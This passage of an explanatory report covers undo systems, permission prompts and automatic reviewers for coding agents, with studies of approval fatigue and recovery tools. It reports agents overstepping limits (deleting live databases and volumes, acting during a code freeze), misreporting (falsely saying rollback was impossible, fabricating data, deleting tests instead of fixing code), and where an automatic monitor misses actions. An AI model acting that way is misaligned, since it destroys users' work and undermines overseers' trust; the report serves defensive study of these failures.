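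Brown and Patterson use "compensation" for both recreating a lost folder and leaving a note in Carol's mailbox, although the note only tells her that a message is gone. They believe users will accept such changes if the explanation is good enough, because mail filters already replace infected messages with explanatory notes. They did not test this belief, which seems reasonable if the missing message is an advertisement but less so if Carol has based a decision on it.

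### What the undo system costs

Brown and Patterson simulated the busiest part of the day for a mail provider with 10,000 users. The undo system added 484 milliseconds to the median mail-reading session, from login to logout. This is less than the delay of about one second at which people usually find a system sluggish, and it is spread across the session.

The log of verbs took up an estimated 0.45 gigabytes a day for every 1,000 users, so a 120-gigabyte disk could hold about three weeks of records for all 10,000 users. This estimate leaves out useless data that the prototype wrote because of a bug, which made the actual log about twice as large. Most of the remaining data was copies of incoming mail.

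Replay was the weak point because it ran only about 1.3 times as fast as peak traffic. The system replayed 8.8 verbs a second, while users generated up to 6.7 a second at peak load. Half an hour of peak traffic would take about 10 minutes to rewind and 23 minutes to replay, not counting the repair. A full day at that load would take about 18 hours to replay, so an operator who notices her error late has to wait much longer for the server to recover. Brown and Patterson attributed the slow replay to opening and closing a connection for every verb, and expected to reduce that time considerably.

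These measurements concern only the computers. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) later tested an undo tool for e-mail services with human participants. They found that it made the service more dependable, but that some of its behaviour needed improvement.

### Later changes, external effects and authority

Both systems try to produce the state that would have existed without the error. Prakash and Knister define a correct undo as one that leaves the document as if the undone operation had never happened and everyone else's operations had. But people respond to what they see, so if the faulty message had never reached Carol, she might not have moved three other messages to the folder she made for it. Replay preserves those moves because they destroy nothing, and she has to tidy up herself. This cautious rule is probably right, because cancelling everything she did after reading the message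 would discard far more good work than bad, but it can't reconstruct what she would have done without the message.

Neither system can undo effects outside its own records. If Carol paid a fraudulent invoice that the faulty filter let through, replay can remove the invoice and explain why, but she still has to ask her bank for a refund. Brown and Patterson say they do not intend to tackle "unsending e-mail on the Internet". In that respect their operator is in the same position as the Hawaii agency after the missile alert, and telling people quickly helps most.

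Someone also has to decide whether to restore. Choudhary and Dewan argue that users must be able to undo one another's commands, just as they can edit one another's text, since a single mistake in a shared program can affect many people. This would let Ann remove Bob's correction along with her own sentence. Locks can prevent the dispute. Prakash and Knister mention the MACE editor, in which a user could undo her changes to a section only if she had locked it before making them and still held the lock. While she held the lock, Ann could always undo her sentence, but Bob would have to wait to correct it.

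On the mail server, the operator decides for everyone whether to undo. Brown and Patterson's prototype rewinds the whole service at once, even if the error affected only a few mailboxes. Until the replay finishes, users can read their mail but not change anything, and new messages are held. Brown and Patterson treat some of these choices as policy for each site to set, and they were working on a version that could rewind one user's mailbox at a time. Carol could then decide for herself whether recovering a lost message was worth having her mailbox replayed. With the prototype, the operator can change 10,000 people's mailboxes without asking any of them, and she may not know which of them have already acted on what they read.

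## Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent changes files and runs commands for one person, who can approve or reject each action before it happens. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, originally left almost all of these decisions to its user. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the default rule as "every file write and bash command asks for approval". Bash is a widely used command shell, so the rule covered most of what the agent could do on the user's computer.

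One advantage of a permission prompt over the confirmation dialogs that appear when people delete files is that it gives the user new information. The man in Norman's dialogue had asked for the deletion himself, so he learned nothing from the computer's question. When an agent proposes a command, the user is reading it for the first time. Suppose the woman with the files "report" and "report-old" asks an agent to remove outdated files, and it proposes to delete "report". She did not choose that file, so she isn't already convinced it is the right one, and she can catch the error just by reading the name.

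Even so, users rarely refuse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accepted 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Claude Code can present a plan for a whole task before starting work, and users reject 39% of those plans. Anthropic thinks the high approval rate suggests that many people approve prompts by reflex, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

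The approval rate doesn't measure how carefully people read the prompts. If one command in 1,000 were harmful, a user who judged every prompt perfectly would approve 99.9% of them. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands.

The comparison with plans is also weaker than it looks, because a user may reject a whole plan over one of its many decisions. If she had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step, she would reject a 16-step plan 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶). The figures do show that plans are a good place to ask, since she can raise all her objections at once, before the agent has done anything that needs reversing.

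### Rules that remove the prompt

Many users avoid prompts by creating standing rules. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some Bash commands run without approval. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which run programs. Allowing an interpreter is almost as broad as allowing every command, because an agent that may run any Python program can write one that deletes a folder. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely.

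*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found a similar pattern among 16 people. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. When offered narrower choices, such as allowing e-mail only to addresses at one company, they granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with an ordinary prompt. The sample is small, but the result suggests some people choose broad permissions because the prompt offers no convenient alternative.

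Broad rules also fit badly with how people judge permissions. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) preferred to decide case by case, and whether they accepted a permission depended on its scope, the task and the environment. Some wanted the agent to stay in a particular folder. A rule that allows all Python programs makes none of these distinctions.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found that permissions mostly grew during a session and that few products offered a way to narrow them again. A user who clicks "Always Allow" to finish one task may therefore remove a safeguard from the next.

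A sandbox can reduce prompts without a broad rule. It is an isolated area where an agent can act without reaching the rest of the computer, so the user only has to approve actions that cross its boundary. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Setting up a sandbox takes work, because each new tool the agent needs may require another opening in the boundary.

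### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, so they knew the right answer was to refuse. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

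Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. An automatic reviewer, a model that decides whether to block the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. The table shows how often the testers and the reviewer agreed. Anthropic published the totals and the two cells for disagreements, and the other cells follow by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked the command | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
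|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, a lower rate than their 13.6% overall. Those six would have brought the total stopped to 943, or 89.6%. Asking people to check whatever the reviewer allowed would therefore have added little protection in this study.

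Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after at least 50 prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many similar requests approve new ones without examining them. It resembles the decline that Vance and colleagues measured with app permissions.

However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when the command would appear. If testers who clicked quickly also saw more prompts, some of the decline would come from differences in who reached the fiftieth prompt, rather than from the effect of the first 49.

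By the formula for deletion dialogs, a prompt saves little time at these rates. Suppose again that one command in 1,000 is harmful and that each harmful command wastes an hour. If people catch 13.6% of them, each prompt saves an average of 0.001 × 0.136 × 3,600 seconds, or about half a second. At 5%, it saves less than a fifth of a second. Few people can read and answer a prompt that quickly, so asking about every command would take more time than it saved unless the potential loss were much larger.

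The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they were probably less careful than developers working on real projects. Laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same weakness. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Developers may do worse when a harmful command looks ordinary. Anthropic was also testing its own product and had a commercial reason to show that fewer prompts are safe. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it, but the 13.6% figure may not hold elsewhere.

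Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend regularly planting known errors in an agent's output to test the people who oversee it. Someone who misses one could take a break or hand over to a colleague. Planted errors might also keep people alert by making harmful requests less rare. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this would be a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could later use to judge performance.

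### What the automatic reviewer lets through

Anthropic introduced the automatic reviewer in March 2026 as part of "auto mode", which replaces most permission prompts. According to Anthropic, the mode allows some actions immediately and sends others to the reviewer. It became generally available in July, and in August Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several subscription plans.

| Action | What happens in auto mode |
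|---|---|
| Reading and searching files | Runs without review |
| Commands that the user has allowed with a narrow rule, such as a code formatter | Run without review |
| Creating or editing files in the project folder | Runs without review |
| Shell commands not covered by such a rule, web requests, outside services and changes to files elsewhere | Go to the reviewer first |

The approach in the third row relies on recovery instead of permission. Programmers usually keep a project under version control, a system that stores earlier versions of files, so they can inspect an agent's edits and reverse them. But version control can restore only versions that someone has saved. Anthropic has since started giving the reviewer information about unsaved work before commands that could discard it.

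Auto mode also suspends the user's broadest allow rules, including those that let any Python program run; otherwise the commands most capable of doing damage would skip the review.

The reviewer targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. By default it has more than 20 blocking rules, including rules against deleting cloud storage in bulk, sending private data to an outside service, disabling security logs and changing shared systems that the agent did not create. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to someone else. The reviewer blocks a deletion like this because the user never identified its target.

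For each decision, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the reviewer to approve something. But with this information missing, if the user never mentioned a particular job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found its name in a list or made it up.

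When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. Claude Code returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is available to answer, the agent stops instead. After a mistaken block, the agent therefore usually needs just one more attempt, and the user may never hear of it.

### Missed actions and the meaning of consent

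Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than its user wanted. In each case, an employee had refused the action at the time or someone had flagged it afterwards. The reviewer missed 17% of these actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The sample also contains only actions that somebody noticed, and people may have overlooked others that the reviewer would have missed too.

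The miss rate reflects a choice to interrupt less often. The reviewer makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, then reasons about any action it would block. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 cases, but it also blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. Adding the second stage cut the mistaken blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

This filtering makes the remaining questions far more useful. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer blocks on average 0.83 harmful actions and four harmless ones per 1,000, so about one block in six is correct. A user asked about only the blocked actions would have good reason to read each one, but she would never see the 0.17 harmful actions per 1,000 that the reviewer let through.

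In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR". A PR, or pull request, is a set of changes that a programmer proposes to add to a shared project. The agent then tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history, although the user had not said that it could destroy earlier versions. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no version that did more good than harm.

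Wang and colleagues argue that a better model cannot fully solve this problem, because instructions are often imprecise and only the user may know what they mean. They found no product, as of April 2026, that used a model to check actions against the user's intent, but they overlooked auto mode, which had been available as a preview since March. Auto mode's errors still fit their argument. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also cites a benchmark in which automatic permission systems missed some overreaching actions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

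The user who wrote "Clean up the PR" knows what she meant. If she reads the prompt carefully, she has an advantage over the automated reviewer when the danger of a command depends on her intention. Anthropic's comparison with 1,053 testers is a poor estimate of how well she would do, because the researchers chose commands that were dangerous whatever the tester had intended. Anthropic said that replacing careful manual approval with the reviewer is arguably a step backwards, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

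Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

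These percentages are weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm. People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different tasks and habits. The percentages also cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily, for example because they contained a blocked command, the harmful share would fall even if auto mode were no safer. The grading model also had to judge whether the user had requested the harmful action, which is the kind of judgement the reviewer most often gets wrong. If both models misread an instruction in the same way, the grader would count an unauthorised action as requested.

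On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the same plans, but gave no new measurements. The August results are newer than the 17% miss rate but do not replace it, because they come from tests that used planted, clearly dangerous commands.

### When to ask

Blocking dangerous commands does not ensure that an agent does what its user wanted. An agent may misunderstand the task at the third file and edit 27 more without breaking any rule. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examines when an agent should stop so that its user can catch such errors.

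They began by watching eight people supervise agents on tasks such as planning a trip and editing an image. In four of the five tasks, people checked only the final result, as most agents expect them to do. If it was wrong, they usually went through four stages, which Zhou and colleagues call confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo:

1. Confirmation: the user compares the result with what she wanted.
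2. Diagnosis: she goes through the agent's steps from the beginning until she finds the first error.
3. Correction: she tells the agent what to do differently.
4. Redo: the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end. One of the seven found checking every step no better and would rather have done the task herself.

Zhou and colleagues turned the cycle into a model that chooses checkpoints to minimise the expected time. Here a checkpoint is simply a point at which the agent pauses for confirmation. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected remaining time is

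*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *Q*(*m*) × [*D*(*m*) + *F* + *R*(*m*) + *V*(*m* − 1)].

Here *c* is the time to confirm, *P* is the chance that every step since the last check is right, and *V*(*j*) is the shortest expected time to finish from step *j*. The sum covers every step *m* at which the first error could occur, and *Q*(*m*) is the chance that it occurs there. *D*(*m*) is the time to diagnose the error, *F* is the time to correct it, and *R*(*m*) is the time to redo the work from step *m* to step *j*. After an error at step *m*, the user has verified only the steps before it, so the last term is *V*(*m* − 1). A computer can solve the equation by starting at the end of the task and working backwards.

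In this example, a task has two steps, and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time. A check takes the user five seconds, as does inspecting one step to find an error. Redoing a step takes the agent 60 seconds. The example omits correction time because every error needs correction, no matter when the user finds it.

If she checks after each step, the expected time *x* for one step is

*x* = 5 + 0.2 × (5 + 60 + *x*),

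which gives 22.5 seconds, or 45 for both steps. The *x* on the right is there because the repeated step may also be wrong. If she checks only at the end, the expected time *y* is

*y* = 5 + 0.2 × (5 + 120 + *y*) + 0.16 × (10 + 60 + 22.5),

which gives 56 seconds. There is a 20% chance that the first step is wrong, and the agent then has to redo both. There is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that only the second is wrong. The user then inspects two steps, but the agent redoes one. Both totals leave out the two minutes for the agent's first attempt, which are the same either way.

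| Chance that each step is right | Check after each step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 45 seconds | 56 seconds |
| 90% | 26 seconds | 28 seconds |
| 95% | 17 seconds | 16 seconds |

The extra check is worthwhile with the less reliable agents, but not with the one that gets 95% of steps right. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated 16-step task. The best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent was right 70% of the time or less, and a single check at the end when it was right 99% of the time.

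They then tested the model's schedules on 48 people from a university community, each of whom supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Every person did each kind of task twice with the error in the same place, once with intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. Tasks with intermediate checks took an average of 229 seconds instead of 265, or 13.54% less time. People spent more time confirming in total, though each check was quicker because it covered fewer steps, and they saved more time than that on diagnosing errors and redoing work. Thirty-nine of the 48 people (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

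Intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time on tasks with early errors and 2% on tasks with errors in the middle, but made tasks with late errors 4.5% slower. An early check also lets the user correct a misunderstanding before the agent builds on it. This is another reason to ask about plans, since a user who rejects a plan corrects the agent before it acts.

The experiment is a limited guide to permission prompts. It compared intermediate checks with a single final check, not with Claude Code's original rule that users approve every action. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A user whose agent is nearly always right might confirm an intermediate result as carelessly as she approves a command.

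The model also assumes the agent can always redo a step, so it counts errors only as lost time. Zhou and colleagues recognise that some errors are irreversible, such as permanently deleting a file or sending an e-mail to the wrong person, and suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions. Suppose the second step in the two-step example sends an e-mail, and sending it after a faulty first step causes ten minutes of unavoidable work. With an agent that is 95% reliable, checking before the e-mail saves at least 30 seconds on average (0.05 × 600 seconds). Without this risk, the same check would lengthen the task by about 1.6 seconds.

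### What the prompt shows

A well-timed prompt still has to give users the information they need to decide. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 products and found that most approval prompts showed the raw command on a single line, and some only asked whether to allow the action. Products showed more useful information, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, mainly for file edits and reviews of finished work.

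It can be hard to tell from a command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever "setup.py" contains. If that file deletes a folder, the deletion does not appear in the prompt, so even a user who reads the prompt carefully could approve it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's automatic reviewer at least considers the contents of scripts that the agent has written.

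Even an exact description of the next action may not give the user enough information to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A misleading note from a supplier causes the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, so the request seems harmless unless the user knows how the agent made the file.

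Hossain and colleagues tested four prompt designs on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per design. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's original instructions. The first design showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's instructions and a full log of the agent's actions. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but stated the overall consequence and linked it to the relevant steps. In the invoice case, the user would read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor.

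| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may also have helped. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the fourth design reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each design,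 so a one-sentence summary may leave out too much.

A summary also creates the risk that the user will trust it when it is wrong. Hossain and colleagues built theirs from a record of the agent's actions instead of the agent's own account, and linked each claim to the evidence. They did not test whether people would notice a false summary.

These volunteers stopped 45% of harmful requests even with the short description, while testers in Anthropic's study stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. The studies differed in their commands and participants, but also in the task. The volunteers only had to judge requests, half of which were harmful. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish coding work and met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones.

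A more informative prompt is therefore worth its extra reading time only where harmful requests are fairly common or very damaging. Compared with the short description, the consequence design took 16.9 seconds longer and stopped a further 30.8% of harmful requests. If those rates held when one request in 1,000 was harmful, the longer prompt would save time overall only if each extra harmful request stopped would have lost the user more than about 15 hours. In 10,000 requests, the user would stop three more of the ten harmful ones but also refuse nearly 600 more harmless ones.

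If an automatic reviewer had already filtered the requests, so that one in six was harmful, the longer prompt would be worthwhile for losses above about five and a half minutes. Hossain and colleagues suggest a similar division of work, in which a monitor would block clear violations and people would see the cases where it lacked evidence, along with what was missing. For "Clean up the PR", the prompt could tell the user that the agent wants to overwrite the shared history and that she has not mentioned doing so. She could respond in a few seconds with the one fact that the reviewer could not know.

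## Files destroyed by coding agents, and a file system with undo

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out Replit, an online service whose AI agent writes and runs programs from instructions in plain English. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent should have changed nothing, but it deleted his live database. When he pressed it to explain, it admitted running database commands without permission, according to Tom's Hardware. It also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't get the data back.

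According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces, the agent told him that it had destroyed every earlier version and that rollback, Replit's command for returning a project to an earlier state, did not work on databases. The software engineer Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed. Replit's description of rollback, which The Stack quotes, lists database changes among the things it reverses.

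Soft deletion and undo help only people who know about them. Lemkin got his information about the undo command from the same agent whose action he wanted to undo. Someone who believed the agent's claim would have started rebuilding the database by hand. The claim was easy to believe. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quoted a 20 July post in which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups, yet reported that Lemkin had no way to roll back the changes.

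Lemkin said the agent also made up reports and user data after the deletion (SFist, 2025). Invented data makes a loss harder to notice than an empty table would, because plausible rows look fine until somebody searches them for a real customer.

The rollback had a drawback too, because it reverses everything after the chosen point, including the user's own edits and the agent's record of the conversation. It works like the rewind on Brown and Patterson's mail server, but with no replay afterwards. Masad responded by promising a better rollback system, a planning-only mode for the agent, and automatic separation of the test database from the one customers use. The separation would probably have helped Lemkin most, since an agent confined to the test database could not have deleted any real records.

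### Backups deleted along with the data

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's test environment. It tried to fix a problem by deleting a storage volume, a virtual disk that holds a database, but this volume held the live customer data. The company's founder, Crane, said in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion also removed all the volume-level backups. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and threw the business into chaos for 30 hours.

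Railway, the company that hosted the database, already had a safeguard against this. When a customer deletes a volume on its website, Railway waits 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer can cancel in the meantime. But the agent sent its command through the API, Railway's interface for other programs. Abdelwahab explains in a post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that deletions there were immediate and could not be undone. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee told them in a support forum thread, *Postgress volume lost*, that the 48 hours applied only to deletions made on the website.

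The difference made some sense when the programs using the API were scripts, because people usually write and test a script before it deletes anything. But an agent decides what to do as it goes along. PocketOS's agent used the interface with the least protection, and its access key gave it far wider powers than its task required.

Accounts of the backups differ. Crane said they sat on the same volume as the live data, so one command removed both, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Abdelwahab writes that the command made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster. Railway recovered the data, but for a day or more PocketOS had no backup it could use itself.

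Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that a command wrongly deletes a company's live data in a given year, and a one in 100 chance that the backup is unusable for an unrelated reason. The chance of losing both is then one in 100,000. If the command that deletes the data also deletes the backup, the chance is one in 1,000, the same as with no backup.

Crane also complained that the API had not asked for confirmation. A confirmation request through the API would have gone to the agent, which had just chosen to delete the volume and was in the same position as the man in Norman's dialogue. Asking Crane might have worked, because he had not chosen the deletion.

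Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to the API and now delays the deletion of backups as well. A mistaken deletion can therefore be reversed if somebody notices it within two days. PocketOS noticed quickly because its customers could not work. But its data was deleted on Friday 24 April, and a firm that closed for the weekend would have returned on Monday morning after the 48 hours had passed.

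### 290 public reports of damage

Lemkin and Crane both recovered their data, but many people who report such losses do not, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, by Zhong and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Iowa State University and Microsoft Research. They collected 290 public reports from 2024 to 2026 in which coding agents had misused files or could have. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, the public lists where users report software faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. They excluded duplicates and cases in which the agent had correctly carried out a destructive action the user had requested.

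The reports describe 158 incidents with confirmed damage, 49 demonstrations of an attack and 83 flaws that had not visibly harmed anyone. Zhong and colleagues studied the consequences only for the 207 incidents and demonstrations. They labelled 100 reports by hand to settle their definitions, then had an AI agent check those labels and draft the others, which the researchers reviewed. Many reports leave out some details, so the percentages in the table are based on different numbers of reports, which the May 2026 copy of the paper gives.

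| Question | Reports that answer it | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| How did the agent react to the damage? | 152 | 68% carried on as if nothing were wrong, 21% recognised the damage and apologised, 11% gave a false account |
| Did the user notice? | 201 | 83% at once, 10% later; in 8% an attacker had designed the harm to be invisible |
| Could the user recover? | 180 | 31% easily, 29% with effort, 17% only in part, 23% not at all |

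The last row means that 40% of users, or about 72, could not fully recover. The outcome is unknown for another 27 of the 207 reports. Counting those, the share would be 35% if all 27 users had fully recovered and 48% if none had.

Users easily recovered files that were in version control, but recovery took effort when they had to find a backup. One person restored a deleted 2,200-line program from an offline copy. Others lost a day's work not yet saved to version control, or personal files that existed nowhere else.

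An agent can destroy files even when it copies them first. One user kept 110 legal documents in iCloud, Apple's online storage, and the files on his computer were empty placeholders for the online versions. The agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. Copying before deleting is a sensible precaution, but it only works if someone checks that the copies aren't empty.

Norman's distinction between slips and mistakes describes people, but it also fits many of these errors. Zhong and colleagues count 27 reports in which the agent used a wrong command or path, which is close to a slip. In one, the agent lost track of its current folder after the user interrupted it, and its command to empty a subfolder ran in the project's main folder, much as Norman's command to close a window reached the wrong window. Errors closer to mistakes were more common. Agents pursued the wrong objective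 in 76 reports, for example by deleting tests instead of fixing the code that failed them. In 50 reports, they extended a task too far. One agent, asked to delete the files it had created, deleted all the project's code.

An agent with a wrong objective, like a person who makes a mistake, gets the result it was aiming for. This may be one reason so many agents carried on. Another is that they often can't see what their commands have changed. For example, a command that runs a script may show only that it has finished.

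### Who was watching, and what public reports leave out

The way users approved actions was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking or had approved by habit. In 31, the permission prompt had not made clear what the command would do. At least six reports involved both problems. One user discovered that an agent kept deleting configuration files and that he had approved each deletion without reading the request. This is unsurprising, since people rarely refuse permission prompts.

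Zhong and colleagues also reviewed the undo features that six products had in early 2026. Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot could reverse only the changes that an agent had made with its built-in editing tools. Gemini CLI and OpenCode relied on the version control system Git, and Codex had no undo. Shell commands, which the built-in undo did not cover, accounted for 65% of the damage. A user of one of these products was in a similar position to the Word 5.1 user who switched to outline mode, because undo worked in most sessions but was unavailable for the change that mattered.

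All these shares come from public reports, which are a poor sample of what agents do because people who lose years of work have more reason to post than people who restore a file in ten seconds. Suppose that people who recovered easily are a tenth as likely to post as everyone else. Every 31 reports of easy recovery would then represent 310 events, and the share of users who could not fully recover would be 40 in 379, or 11%, instead of 40%.

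Other biases run in the opposite direction. Users can't report losses they haven't discovered, so the 83% figure for damage noticed at once is probably too high. People who complain about a product may not mention that they had switched off its prompts, so the figure of 105 may be too low. Because most reports come from GitHub issues, a product with a busy public issue list will appear often however safe it is. Most importantly, nobody knows how many sessions went well, so the study can show how agents damage files and how users fare afterwards, but not how likely a given session is to end badly.

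### One destructive command in YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues conclude that neither the model nor the user can reliably tell what a command will do to files, and that the file system, the part of an operating system that stores files and finds them by name, can better record what the command does. They built a file system called YoloFS, after "YOLO mode", a nickname for letting an agent run without permission prompts. It sits between the agent's commands and the computer's ordinary file system, so any change a command makes to a file has to pass through it, however the command is written.

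The central technique is staging, which keeps changes separate from the real files until a person accepts them. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy the layout of a program, "app.js", in a project folder that also contains a manual, "guide.txt". The project has a formatting script that, unknown to the user and the agent, garbles the program and deletes the manual. One of the researchers' tests used a similar script.

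1. The agent runs the script, which opens "app.js" in order to change it. YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and sends the changes to the copy.
2. The script deletes "guide.txt". YoloFS records that the agent should no longer see a file with that name, but leaves the real file where it is.
3. The script finishes. YoloFS takes a snapshot, a record of the state at that moment, and shows the agent a list of the changes: one file modified and one deleted.
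4. The agent concludes that a formatting script should not delete a manual. It returns to the state before the command, a step that Zhong and colleagues call travel.
5. The agent reads the script, finds the fault and tidies "app.js" itself.
6. The user reviews the session. She sees a single modified file and commits it, which replaces the real "app.js" with the tidied version.

| After this step | Real folder | Folder as the agent sees it |
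|---|---|---|
| The script has run | original app.js, guide.txt | garbled app.js |
| The agent has travelled back | original app.js, guide.txt | original app.js, guide.txt |
| The agent has tidied the program | original app.js, guide.txt | tidied app.js, guide.txt |
| The user has committed | tidied app.js, guide.txt | tidied app.js, guide.txt |

The real folder changes only at the last step. If the agent had missed the deletion, the user would have found "guide.txt" on the list of deleted files. She could then have aborted the session, which discards every staged change, or left the changes staged while she decided. The agent cannot make either choice for her, and it cannot commit its own work.

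In Word 6, a long undo was risky because one new edit destroyed everything the user had undone. YoloFS avoids this by keeping a journal of every change, including what was there before, and never deleting an entry when the agent goes back. Suppose the agent runs command A, then B, decides B was a mistake, returns to the state after A and runs C. If it then finds that B was right, it can return to the state after B and continue with D. To build the final state, YoloFS replays the journal entries for A, B and D and skips C. The entries for C stay in the journal, where the user can inspect them. YoloFS's *Design and implementation* gives this as a second reason for keeping them, since erasing the abandoned steps would also erase the evidence of what the agent had done.

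Travel restores a whole state, so, like ordinary undo in a word processor, it can discard good changes along with bad ones. An agent that notices the missing manual ten commands later has to give up the good work it did in between or copy it into the restored state. The list of changes after every command makes such a late discovery less likely.

Git, which most programmers already use, can provide part of this protection. However, it tracks only the files its users choose, and they often tell it to ignore large or sensitive ones. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete, so the history is exposed in the same way as PocketOS's backups. YoloFS can restore that folder too, because it treats it like any other.

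Snapshots also have to be fast, or people will do without them. Teitelman's programmers skipped saving their work before a risky step partly because saving was slow. In a test based on real work on the Linux operating system, YoloFS ran as fast as the ordinary file system, except that it took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files at the end. It does not slow down as snapshots accumulate.

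### Eleven commands with hidden damage

To test the design, Zhong and colleagues prepared 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as one that checks code for errors or prepares a program for release, also did damage. Some of the harmful instructions were in a short, readable script, while others were several files deep or in a compiled program with no readable source. The researchers gave the same tasks to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS, and to three competing products. They did not tell the agent to watch for destructive changes.

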